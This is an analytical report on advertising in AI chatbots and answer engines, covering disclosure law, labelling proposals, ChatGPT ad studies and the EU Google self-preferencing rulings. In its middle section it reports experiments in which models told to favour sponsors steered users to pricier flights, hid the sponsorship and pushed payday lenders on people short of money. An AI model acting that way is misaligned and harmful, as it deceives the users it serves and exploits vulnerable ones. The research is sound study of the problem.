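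The British equivalent is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025. It keeps the ban on undisclosed paid editorial content and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. It also bans fake consumer reviews and requires anyone who publishes reviews, or information derived from them, to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. An AI summary of what buyers think of a chair looks very much like such information. If so, an operator in Britain has a duty that doesn't depend on payment, but it covers only posts presented as customers' reviews, which Firm B's list is not.

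The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, covering matters such as manipulative design and hidden advertising by influencers, and its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal has no legal force until the Parliament and the member states agree on it, which usually takes years. When ChatGPT began showing ads in Europe in August, it was still unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

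### An ad below the answer

If ErgoChair buys an ad that appears under Alice's answer, ErgoChair may not hide that the message is its own, and OpenAI has to keep the ad distinguishable from the answer. OpenAI's duty comes from the FTC's search guidance in the US, and from point 11a or the electronic commerce rules in the EU.

OpenAI seems to comply, with the reservations about the moved label and the missing link. In Snyder's screenshots, a menu on the ad lets the user ask ChatGPT a question about it. The labelling rules do not settle whether the "Ad" marker should extend to the reply, which is supposed to be independent but concerns a product that an advertiser paid to bring into the conversation. If Alice asks whether the ErgoChair is any good, ChatGPT should be as willing to mention a rival as it would have been without the ad.

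### A paid mention inside the answer

OpenAI says it does not sell placement in its answers, and an operator that did would have the clearest duty to disclose it. In 2013, FTC staff gave the example of a social network that recommends restaurants its users' friends have enjoyed. According to Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”*, the network should label the restaurants as advertising if payment even partly affects which ones appear or in what order. An AI answer that names ErgoChair because ErgoChair paid should be labeled for the same reason. Point 11a leads to the same result in Europe.

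Labeling a paid sentence might not be enough, because it would have the same voice and typeface as the unpaid sentences around it. That is close to the FTC's 1967 example of an ad so deceptive in format that no caption can cure it. Putting the ad in a separate box avoids this problem. If the operator has promised independent answers, the paid sentence would also make that promise false, which is the problem LendEDU faced.

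Commissions are a less obvious way to pay. If shops pay an operator 8% on each sale and one shop offers 12% to be named first, that is payment for ranking under the EU rules. If every shop pays 8% and the engine ignores the fee when choosing among them, point 11a probably doesn't apply. But the operator still earns more if Alice buys a new chair than if she keeps her old one, and it would be prudent to disclose that. Snyder makes a similar point about affiliate arrangements, which readers are less likely to notice than an ordinary ad.

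Search Engine Land raised another problem, paid inclusion, in which a firm pays to enter the pool of candidates but not to rank higher. It complained that search engines were ignoring or reinterpreting the FTC's guidance on the practice. With a hard cutoff, paying to enter the pool can be worth a great deal to a small firm that the engine would not otherwise find.

### A cited affiliate page

Suppose a magazine tests chairs, recommends Firm A's, and earns a commission when readers buy through its links. Under American guidance on endorsements, the magazine should disclose the commission clearly, near the recommendation, and it does. An answer engine reads the page and tells Alice that testers prefer Firm A's chair, with a link to the magazine. Alice doesn't open the link, so she never sees the disclosure.

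Nobody has obviously broken a rule here. The magazine disclosed its interest on its own page and did not write the answer. The operator received nothing, so the rules on paid results don't apply to it. An old FTC principle on "misleading door openers" has some bearing. Under it, a seller who deceives at first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later, so relying on a disclosure that readers reach only after the recommendation would be risky. But the principle concerns sellers who disguise their own approach, and the operator is not selling the chair.

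The best legal argument for holding the operator responsible probably comes from the FTC's native advertising guide, which warns everyone who helps create or present such ads to make sure they don't mislead. The FTC has acted against advertising agencies and affiliate networks on that basis. Those companies were paid to take part in the promotion, though, and applying the same reasoning to an engine that merely summarises a public page would be a considerable stretch.

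If ErgoChair paid a blogger and neither disclosed it, however, both are in breach of Section 5 in the United States, and ErgoChair is in breach of point 11 in the EU. The engine will still repeat the blogger's praise.

### A cited self-promotional listicle

Firm B's "best office chairs" list carries Firm B's name, so under the American test Firm B has little to disclose unless it claims the list is based on independent tests or invents such tests. The EU position is similar.

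Firm B's list was acceptable because the firm was openly praising its own product, and an AI answer can remove that openness. If the engine tells Alice that "reviewers rank Firm B's chair first", the firm's self-praise looks like an independent opinion. The trampoline brothers had to build fake websites to create that impression. Firm B did not write the engine's sentence, and the operator had no interest in it. The American and EU rules on paid promotion and sham reviewers all require someone who paid or disguised himself, and nobody did either here.

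A regulator would have to rely on the general ban on misleading consumers. In the United States, it could argue that the operator's claims of unbiased answers make the sentence deceptive, but the FTC's own 2026 proposal excludes ordinary errors. In the EU, *RLvS* suggests that an unpaid operator isn't engaged in promotion. British law may leave slightly more room for a case, since its definition of a commercial practice includes promoting another trader's product, but it is a stretch to call an unpaid mistake "promoting". The case would be stronger if the regulator had shown the operator that its engine regularly described firms' own lists as reviews and the operator had left it that way, because the mistake would then start to look deliberate.

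### Labelling the answer

In a position paper, Wen and colleagues propose to close part of this gap by having operators label an answer when its sources have a material commercial connection. They also ask policymakers to extend FTC-style disclosure to answer engines. The triggers for the label are signals that software can read with little ambiguity. Affiliate links usually contain a tracking code that identifies who should receive the commission, Google already asks sites to put sponsorship markup on paid links, and some pages contain structured data about their funding.

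The operator would test the triggers on pages that people have already classified. It would adjust them for high precision, meaning that few honest pages get a label, and publish the error rates. It would then run experiments on the label's wording and position, and add a short note saying that a commercial signal doesn't make a source wrong.

The objection is that a yes-or-no label can't avoid both missing interested sources and labeling honest ones. An operator that tries to catch every interested source will label many honest ones, and readers will trust those sources less. On this view, operators should fight manipulation through ranking and spam rules instead. Wen and colleagues reply that unreliable signals are a reason to label narrowly, and that without labels, readers can't see the commercial influence.

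That answers the worry about false labels, but a narrow label also misses a lot. The table follows 1,000 cited pages, with invented numbers.

| Type of page | Pages | Pages with a clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that earn commission | 150 | 120 |
| Firms' own lists, openly published | 60 | 0 |
| Promotion disguised as independent | 45 | 0 |
| Pages with no interest in the product | 745 | 5 |

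The operator labels 125 pages, 120 of them correctly (96% precision), but those 120 are only 47% of the 255 interested pages and include none of the disguised ones. Readers might reasonably assume that an unlabelled source is independent, in which case labelling would help the disguised pages. It would also give reviewers who now mark paid links a reason to stop. Wen and colleagues suggest demoting or excluding sources that hide their interest, which would counter that incentive, but operators would first have to identify those sources.

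Over-labelling can also happen if too many pages can trigger the label. Wen and colleagues would show it if a signal appears in any retained page or in a page cited for a key claim. In Chen and Koudas's study, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. If 12.5% of pages have a signal and those pages are spread at random, an answer with 26 retained pages has a 97% chance of including at least one. Nearly every shopping answer would then have the label, and users would soon stop reading it. If only the three cited pages counted, the chance would be 33%. The trigger should therefore be limited to pages that support a claim in the answer, and the label should sit next to that claim.

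Firms' own lists also have a clear signal, which the paper doesn't name: the site that recommends a product belongs to the company that sells it. In the table, checking for this would add the 60 openly published lists, raising the share of interested pages found to 71% and precision to 97%. The check needs no new markup, and Firm B can't easily avoid it without moving the list to a site that hides its ownership, at which point the American rule on company-controlled reviewers begins to apply. Instead of showing a badge, the engine could write that Firm B ranks its own chair first.

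## What sponsorship does to an assistant's answers and to readers

A label on an ad or a source helps Alice only if the model passes it on and she notices it. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly with prompts and chatbots they wrote themselves. These experiments show what could happen if an operator mixed advertising into its answers. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, and only a few studies have looked at the ads ChatGPT shows.

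### An instruction to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play the assistant on a travel booking site. The models came from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, and the newest dated from late 2025. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the assistant to prioritise airlines that paid the site a commission but did not require it to. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

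The researchers derived seven kinds of conflict from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and from American advertising law. Five involved flights, and the other two involved a maths problem and a customer short of money.

| Situation | What would serve the sponsor | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, the sponsored one about twice the price | Recommending the expensive flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time: Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
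| The customer asks to book an unsponsored airline | Bringing up the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The model describes both flights | Making the sponsored one sound better | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| The model brings up a sponsored flight | Not mentioning the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight costs more | Leaving out the price | 21% on average, mostly older or weaker models |
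| The customer asks for help with a maths problem | Adding a plug for a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 never |
| A customer in financial trouble asks for advice | Recommending a payday lender | Over 60% for every model shown except Claude 4.5 Opus (0% to 1%) |

The models' answers contained no false facts about the flights and got the maths problem right every time. They favoured the sponsor through what they recommended, emphasised or left out, which is harder for a customer to catch than a lie. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted the sponsor in most tests, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

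Telling the model to put the customer first had mixed results. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently above 90% of the time. The researchers offer no explanation for this, and an operator would have to test its own model to see how the instruction affects it.

### Who gets the expensive flight

Models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged customers 64% of the time and to disadvantaged ones 49% of the time. To separate the customer's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for wealth and commission and fitted this equation:

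P(sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*₁)

Here *c*₀ is the price of the ordinary flight, *c*₁ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A large β means the model gives a lot of weight to the customer's costs, and a large γ means it gives a lot of weight to the company's commission.

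If the flights cost $600 and $1,350, the price term is −750/500, or −1.5, for a customer with $500. For a customer with $200,000 it is about −0.004, so the extra cost barely affects the calculation. Most models gave the extra cost less weight for wealthier customers, but they responded less consistently to the commission. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time.

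Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. The share of sponsored recommendations rose from 10–15% for a customer with $500 to about 90% for one with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share by no more than seven points, so the instruction to favour the sponsor distorted this model's advice about as much for a small commission as for a large one.

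### Does the result hold up?

Maier and colleagues reran the experiments on ten models with openly available weights, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and reproduced the main finding. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials and the two OpenAI models did so in 53%, but rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. All ten open models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer seemed well off.

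The exact numbers are less certain, because another model has to classify each reply. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, while the smaller GPT-4o mini classified 71% that way. Judgements about hidden sponsorship varied even more, with GPT-4o finding it in 33% of replies and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in 5%. Wu and colleagues relied on GPT-4o alone, so their 65% for concealment is probably the least reliable of their averages.

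Maier and colleagues also report a near-exact match on α for GPT-3.5, 0.81 against the original 0.86, but the two numbers probably use different scales. The original α values are all at most 1, and the original text calls them base recommendation rates, so 0.86 looks like a probability of 86%. The new 0.81 still has to go through σ, which gives a probability of 69%.

### A request from the user

The reproduction added four requests that a customer could type after the list of flights, each at most thirty tokens (about twenty words) long.

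| What the customer adds | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

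Maier and colleagues conclude that the last request removed the effect on every model they tested, but their figures show one exception. IBM's small granite-4.0-micro still chose the sponsored flight in 8% of trials. An operator's system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request lowered it to zero.

The title credits the table, but the request also includes a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule did nearly as well without a table on the open models, and nobody tested a table without the rule. Alice could not use this method directly, because she wants the best chair, not the cheapest acceptable one. The models were also given both flights. If an operator's search had already dropped the unsponsored flight, a neutral table would list only sponsored flights.

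Payday loans are the exception that worries the researchers most. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count too. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few for such a precise estimate. They tried their four requests only on flights, so their claim that such requests won't protect a desperate borrower rests on the argument that such a person is in no position to shop around. That is plausible, but a borrower who asked for a table of every option and its total cost might well get better advice.

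### Ads that reach the model through its tools

A model acting as an agent searches, compares or buys by calling outside tools. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool put its results into the text the model reads. If a shopping tool lists a paid product first, the user sees only the answer the model bases on that list, not the list itself.

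*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common advertising is in publicly available tools. In November 2026 the researchers reached 101,363 open MCP endpoints, the addresses at which tools answer requests. Of these, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads when the researchers queried them. The true share may be higher, because another 159,724 endpoints required a login.

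Advertising in tools is rare but poorly disclosed. The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five things that American and EU guidance asks for: a label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and separation from ordinary results. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 42% had none of the five. About two thirds of the links also hid where they led. The ads changed with the user's question, and adding an intention to buy to the question changed them about as much as changing its subject did, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

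Most of the ads whose type the researchers could identify were affiliate links, with 2,954 of them compared with 197 sponsored items that a tool had added to its results. An affiliate link earns the tool's owner a commission on a result that the tool might have returned anyway. Both kinds of ad pay the tool's owner, so an operator's promise not to sell its answers doesn't cover them.

Experiments give tool owners a reason to leave sponsored items unlabelled. Pouryousef and colleagues summarise several in which agents chose an item less often when it carried a "Sponsored" label. One of these studies, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, 2026), reports that this effect shrinks when the system prompt says that the agent works for a booking platform. Agents told that they serve the seller seem less likely to avoid advertised items, as the flight experiments would suggest.

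Pouryousef and colleagues want each ad in a tool's results to carry a separate field with its label, advertiser, reason and destination. Alice's app would show this field beside the product whatever the model wrote. A dishonest tool owner could leave the field empty. The app could catch some of these omissions, because about 42% of the ad links contain a visible affiliate code.

### Whether readers notice

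Readers can overlook a label even when an app shows one. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in final form in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's models of the time. It guessed each user's interests from the conversation, picked at random one of ten products linked to the topic to imitate an auction, and worked that product into its reply. A request to plan a trip to Seoul, for instance, counted as travel and could bring up a travel brand.

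The 179 participants each used a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads with a disclosure in the corner of the window. Even with the disclosure, 49.15% noticed no ads. That figure matches 29 people in a group of 59, about a third of the sample, so the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 62%. Many participants noticed the chatbot naming products but didn't think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads.

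People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than answers with no ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, and once they learned what it was doing, they called it manipulative. An operator that tuned its product to user ratings alone would therefore drift towards hidden ads. The label in the experiment sat in a corner, away from the ads, and failed for about half of readers. FTC staff want the label next to the result it describes, and a label on the sentence itself might do better.

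Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested labels of that kind in *LLMAdBench*. They took 258 conversations, each with a fixed answer and a fixed ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared every pair of positions, once with the ad labelled as sponsored and once without the label, and answered six questions each time, for a total of 18,576 judgements. The ads were typically 25 words long, in answers of about 200.

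Positions that made the ad easier to notice were generally less popular, so advertisers and readers want different things. Labelling the ad as sponsored moved people's preferred position towards the end of the answer, which is roughly where ChatGPT puts its ads. But these results don't show whether readers would spot an unlabelled ad, because one of the six questions asked which version made the ad easier to see, so everyone knew it was there.

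Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent model reversed about a quarter of its choices when the two versions swapped places. An operator that tested ad designs on models instead of people would get unreliable answers.

These findings are about what people notice and prefer, and they reveal little about what people go on to buy. Maier and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. A shopping assistant with Alice's chat history would have similar information, but persuading someone in a debate is different from selling them a chair.

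### The ads that ChatGPT shows

The best evidence about a deployed product comes from a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss their team's analysis in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article for the Brookings Institution. The analysis is presumably *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which the three published in August with Ro Encarnación.

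For that study, the researchers set up 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial mixes, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and information companies placed about 57% of the ads. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text, so the laboratory findings about products mentioned within an answer don't directly apply. Simulated accounts also can't show whether a real person would notice the "Ad" label.

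Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. Over a difference of $50,000, that compounds to 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36, so the richer account's odds are little more than a third of the poorer one's. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. They can't say why income matters. The accounts may have talked about different things, or advertisers may have aimed at different areas.

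In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, examined how the ads relate to the answers and reported that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the question. According to Search Engine Land, answers cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%. Search Engine Land concluded that buying an ad doesn't appear to make a brand much more likely to feature in the answer.

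The figures can't support that conclusion without a baseline. If ChatGPT would name the same brands in 4.4% of answers without advertising, the ads have no effect on mentions, but if it would name them in only 2%, the ads have more than doubled their mentions. The low percentages do rule out a crude arrangement in which every advertiser gets a recommendation, but they are consistent with a subtler bias.

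### How to test answer independence

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that technology companies have a long history of putting advertising revenue ahead of ethics. Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's causal claim with an experiment, without having to trust the company.

A simple test compares two groups of accounts on the free plan, one with ads and one without. The second group can turn ads off, an option the Go plan lacked at launch, according to Bonifield (2026), in *ChatGPT’s cheapest options now show you ads*. Paid accounts shouldn't be the comparison group, because paying customers may get a different model. The two groups should have the same location and no saved memories, and should ask the same questions at the same times. Both should stay within the lower message limit for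 accounts without ads.

The researchers would choose the advertisers in advance and count how often each group's answers name them. They would count every answer from the accounts with ads, including answers that came without one. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI uses a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns and then runs the auction. Ads therefore appear in conversations where the product is already relevant and the answer would be more likely to name it anyway. Researchers who compared answers that came with an ad to answers that didn't would mistake the effect of this relevance for the ad's influence.

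Answers vary from run to run, so the test needs many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of mention without and with ads. If ChatGPT names a brand in 10% of answers without ads, the numbers are as follows.

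| Rate of mention with ads | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 13% | 1,800 |
| 11% | 14,700 |

The simulated accounts held more than 127,000 conversations, so a university team could manage even the last row. The formula treats answers as independent, but answers to the same question are not, so the researchers should use several hundred questions rather than repeat a few of them thousands of times. They should also check whether mentions of advertisers fall, because an operator could leave advertisers out of its answers to make them keep buying ads.

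This version has a serious flaw. If OpenAI favoured its advertisers in everyone's answers, accounts with and without ads would see the same bias, and the comparison would show no difference. Detecting that bias requires changing who advertises. Suppose a hundred small firms agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly chose fifty to buy ChatGPT ads for three months. Accounts without ads would ask about all hundred firms' products before and during the campaign. If the fifty advertisers gained mentions that the other fifty didn't, something about paying OpenAI had changed the answers.

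Small firms suit this test because they start with few mentions and little outside advertising that could affect the result. Researchers have to choose the advertisers at random, for the same reason as in a test of self-promotional lists. The ads might still lead some people to write about the firms on the web, and ChatGPT's search could find those pages. The researchers could estimate that effect by asking another company's engine the same questions.

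If the test found no difference, it would only set an upper limit on any influence. With 1,800 answers in each group and equal rates of about 10%, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about two percentage points. To rule out a slower effect, such as a later model learning from users' clicks on ads, they would have to repeat the test after each new release.

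## When the operator favours its own services: the EU rulings

An operator that takes no money from advertisers can still gain from its answers if they recommend services it owns. Google runs a search engine and also compares prices for chairs, hotels and flights. When Alice searches for an office chair, Google decides whether she sees its own comparison or a rival's.

The EU has fined Google twice for favouring its own services, in 2017 under competition law and in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Both cases concern the ordinary results page, but the 2026 decision uses a three-part test that the Commission could also apply to AI answers.

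### Google Shopping

A comparison shopping service shows what different shops charge for the same product. In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, objected to two things Google did together. Google put its own comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the results, and it used ranking algorithms that pushed rival services down but did not apply to its own.

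The Commission found that even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The ten first-page results received about 95% of the clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on the second page received about 1%. Most shoppers were therefore unlikely to see these rivals, just as users are unlikely to see a source that ranks too low to be included in an AI answer. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position, and the EU's courts later upheld the decision, as PYMNTS recounts.

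Google appealed twice. In 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the fine and agreed that Google had harmed competition between comparison services, but found that the Commission had not proved any harm to competition between general search engines. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024.

The Court of Justice held that whether a dominant company competes unfairly when it treats its own products better than its rivals' products depends on the circumstances. In this case it was unfair because comparison sites depended on visits from Google's results, users mostly click on the first few results, and the sites had no good way to replace the visits that Google diverted. A search engine with 2% of all searches could presumably put its own comparison box first without breaking this rule, because no comparison site would depend on it.

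Google had also argued that the Commission had to prove that a place in Google's boxes was indispensable to its rivals. Courts apply that strict test to companies that refuse to supply a competitor at all. The Court of Justice rejected the argument because Google let rivals into its results, but on worse terms.

A finding of abuse also helps rivals who sue for damages. On 18 July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded Klarna damages for harm to comparison shopping. PPC Land put Google's loss at £950 million.

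### A rule that skips the question of harm

The Commission took six and a half years from opening proceedings to reaching its Google Shopping decision, and the appeals took another seven. The DMA is partly a response to that delay. Under it, the Commission designates a large platform company as a gatekeeper and lists the services that make it one. The gatekeeper's duties then apply to those services without a new inquiry into whether it dominates a market.

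In September 2023, the Commission designated Alphabet, Google's parent company, and listed Google Search among eight services. Since 7 March 2024, Article 6(5) has barred Alphabet from treating its own services more favourably in ranking than similar services from third parties, and has required it to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions.

| | Google Shopping decision (2017) | DMA decision (2026) |
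|---|---|---|
| Rule | No abuse of a dominant position | No favouring of a gatekeeper's own services in ranking |
| What comes first | Proof that Google dominates a market | Designation of Google Search |
| Services covered | Comparison shopping | Nine services |
| Harm to competition | The Commission had to show that harm was at least possible | The Commission need not show any |
| Time from opening the case to the decision | Six and a half years | 28 months |
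| Fine | €2.42 billion | €460 million |

The European Commission adopted the second decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), on 23 July 2026. It names Alphabet's services for comparing products, flights, trains and lodging, its service for finding local places, Google Maps, and its translations, sports results and games. PPC Land, which read all 153 pages, describes a three-part test. The test is met when Alphabet offers a service separate from Google Search on or beside the results, third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

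### When a box becomes a separate service

EU law describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns information related to their query. The Commission treats a box on the results page as a separate service if the box does something else, which the Commission can show in two ways.

One way to draw the line is by what users can do in the box. For purchases, the line falls where users can filter and compare competing offers on the results page. Google's hotel unit, for example, had a map that users could zoom and drag, a picker for dates and guests, and up to four offers below. For other searches, the line falls where users can do something on the page unrelated to searching the internet. A person who searches for "play solitaire", for example, gets a game with a play button, which Google wrote itself rather than found on the web.

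The other way is to look at where the content comes from. If Google fills a box from partners it has chosen, rather than from a search of all websites, the box is a separate service whatever users can do in it. Sports results are on the list because Google fills the sports pane mostly with data it licenses from a particular group of suppliers, while sports sites such as Kicker.de and lequipe.fr appear as ordinary links.

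The shopping ads failed for both reasons. Only comparison shopping services may bid for places in Google's product ads unit, so a chair shop has to go through one of them. Google Shopping bids in the same auctions as its rivals, but nearly all the ads link to a shop rather than to the comparison service that placed the bid. A rival can therefore put a chair in Google's unit, but Alice still compares chairs on Google's page and probably never sees the rival's site.

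### Similar services and equal prominence

Alphabet argued that a third party's service is similar only if users treat it as an alternative. The Commission disagreed and compared what the services do. Suppose that, without Google's hotel unit, most of its users would phone a hotel and never visit a booking site. Google could argue under competition law that its unit and the booking site don't compete, but the two are still similar under the Commission's reading of the DMA because both let users compare hotels and their prices.

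The last part of the test concerns ranking, which the Commission interprets broadly. It covers how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it gets pictures or a featured unit, and how far users can interact with it. A rival can therefore be the first ordinary link on the page and still be ranked less favourably than Google's own service. Google gave its products unit a preview page with ratings and shipping costs, and a Products tab at the top of the results, but no single comparison site had its own tab. Buttons for directions opened Google Maps, while competing travel sites had no such link to their own maps.

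The Commission also found that Google does not treat rivals equally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners before it will show them as prominently as its own service, because they then become suppliers to that service.

Alphabet objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rivals, hotels or users. The Commission answered that it doesn't need any, because its assessment under the DMA doesn't depend on effects on competition in a given market. It added that lower prominence may itself be a disadvantage for a firm that users would otherwise have seen. The DMA also requires the gatekeeper to show that its measures work. In the Google Shopping case, by contrast, the Commission had to establish how much traffic the rivals lost and why they couldn't replace it.

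### Alphabet's defence

Alphabet's main objection was to the definition of a search engine.

| Alphabet's argument | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| The DMA lets search results take any format, including direct answers | True, but a unit's functions can still make it a separate service |
| "All websites" is a minimum condition for being a search engine, and does not limit what results it may show | A unit that draws on a selected pool of partners is not the output of a search engine |
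| A separate service exists only if users use it for a different purpose, which takes evidence about users | The unit's functions and tasks reveal its purpose, so no survey is necessary |
| The Commission does not normally fine companies in novel cases | Alphabet "could not have been unaware" that it was in breach |

I think Alphabet's best argument is that a good search engine needs licensed data and direct feeds as well as crawling, the automated reading of web pages, because crawling misses fresh information and anything that isn't text. That is plainly true of hotel prices, which can change between two visits by a crawler. Read strictly, the Commission's second route means that the same box of football scores is a search result if Google copies the scores from websites, but a separate service if Google pays for accurate ones.

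The Commission's reasoning is easier to understand from the position of the firms Google leaves out. A sports site can get into ordinary results by publishing a good page, but it can't get into the sports pane unless Google chooses it as a supplier. The feeds help users but hurt rivals, and the DMA gives priority to the rivals' access.

### The fine and the order

The €460 million fine is about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover, far below the DMA's maximum of 10%. The Commission set it low partly because this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. The order to stop matters more than the fine. Alphabet had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could, by a further decision, impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On Alphabet's 2025 turnover of about €356.5 billion, that is almost €49 million a day, so ten days of delay could cost more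 than the fine.

The Commission let Alphabet choose how to comply. Google could give similar services the same prominence as its own, remove the extra prominence of its own, or do something in between. The order also bars any conduct with an equivalent object or effect.

Google rejected the decision and said it was considering an appeal, PPC Land (2026) reported. An appeal would not suspend the order. The appeal Google announced on 29 September is against a separate order, issued in July, which requires it to share search data and open Android to rival AI services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Five days after the decision, Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reported that Google's rivals had begun preparing claims for damages.

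### The September redesign

Google changed its results pages in the European Economic Area (EEA) on 8 September 2026. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) describes reworked units for aggregators and new ones for suppliers, covering hotels, flights, transport and products. An aggregator, such as Expedia, compares or resells what suppliers, such as hotels and airlines, offer.

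According to Google, an aggregator unit opens with results from the top-ranked aggregator, such as a list of Paris hotels with photos and prices. Users can switch to another aggregator, and clicking a result opens that aggregator's website. Google shows only one aggregator unit at a time, and the supplier unit appears only when the aggregator unit does. Users in the EU can no longer filter the supplier unit by travel dates, see live prices or narrow it with tags such as "budget", according to Skift, a travel news service.

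The design gives the top aggregator much of what Google used to keep for itself, but it helps other aggregators far less. *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, a Reuters report by Foo, describes one specialised search engine at the top of the page and two more below it with fewer details. Google's algorithm sets the order. A small comparison site ranked fourth therefore gains almost nothing.

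To join the unit, an aggregator needs Google's approval and must supply its data through a feed or a live connection. This looks rather like the arrangement the Commission criticised, in which rivals must become partners to get equal prominence. Google could reply that the requirement is justified this time because nobody can show live flight prices without a live connection, and that users now leave Google's page for the aggregator's. Search specialist Lluc Penycate, in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), described the hotel unit as listing Google alongside Expedia and Priceline. If so, a fair test would be whether Google's own service must meet the same conditions and is ranked the same way.

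Rental Scale-Up's *DMA Fallout* reports that Google removed vacation rentals from Search in Europe and left them out of its new formats. Rail, airline and hospitality groups had warned on the day of the fine, in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), that nobody had yet resolved how compliance would work in practice.

### Did the EU make search worse?

Google told Reuters that the redesign was the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29 years. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and help online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. Google said it had tested the changes on millions of European users, who were often dissatisfied and had to retype their searches. It also said earlier DMA changes had cut free traffic to businesses' own booking pages by 30%.

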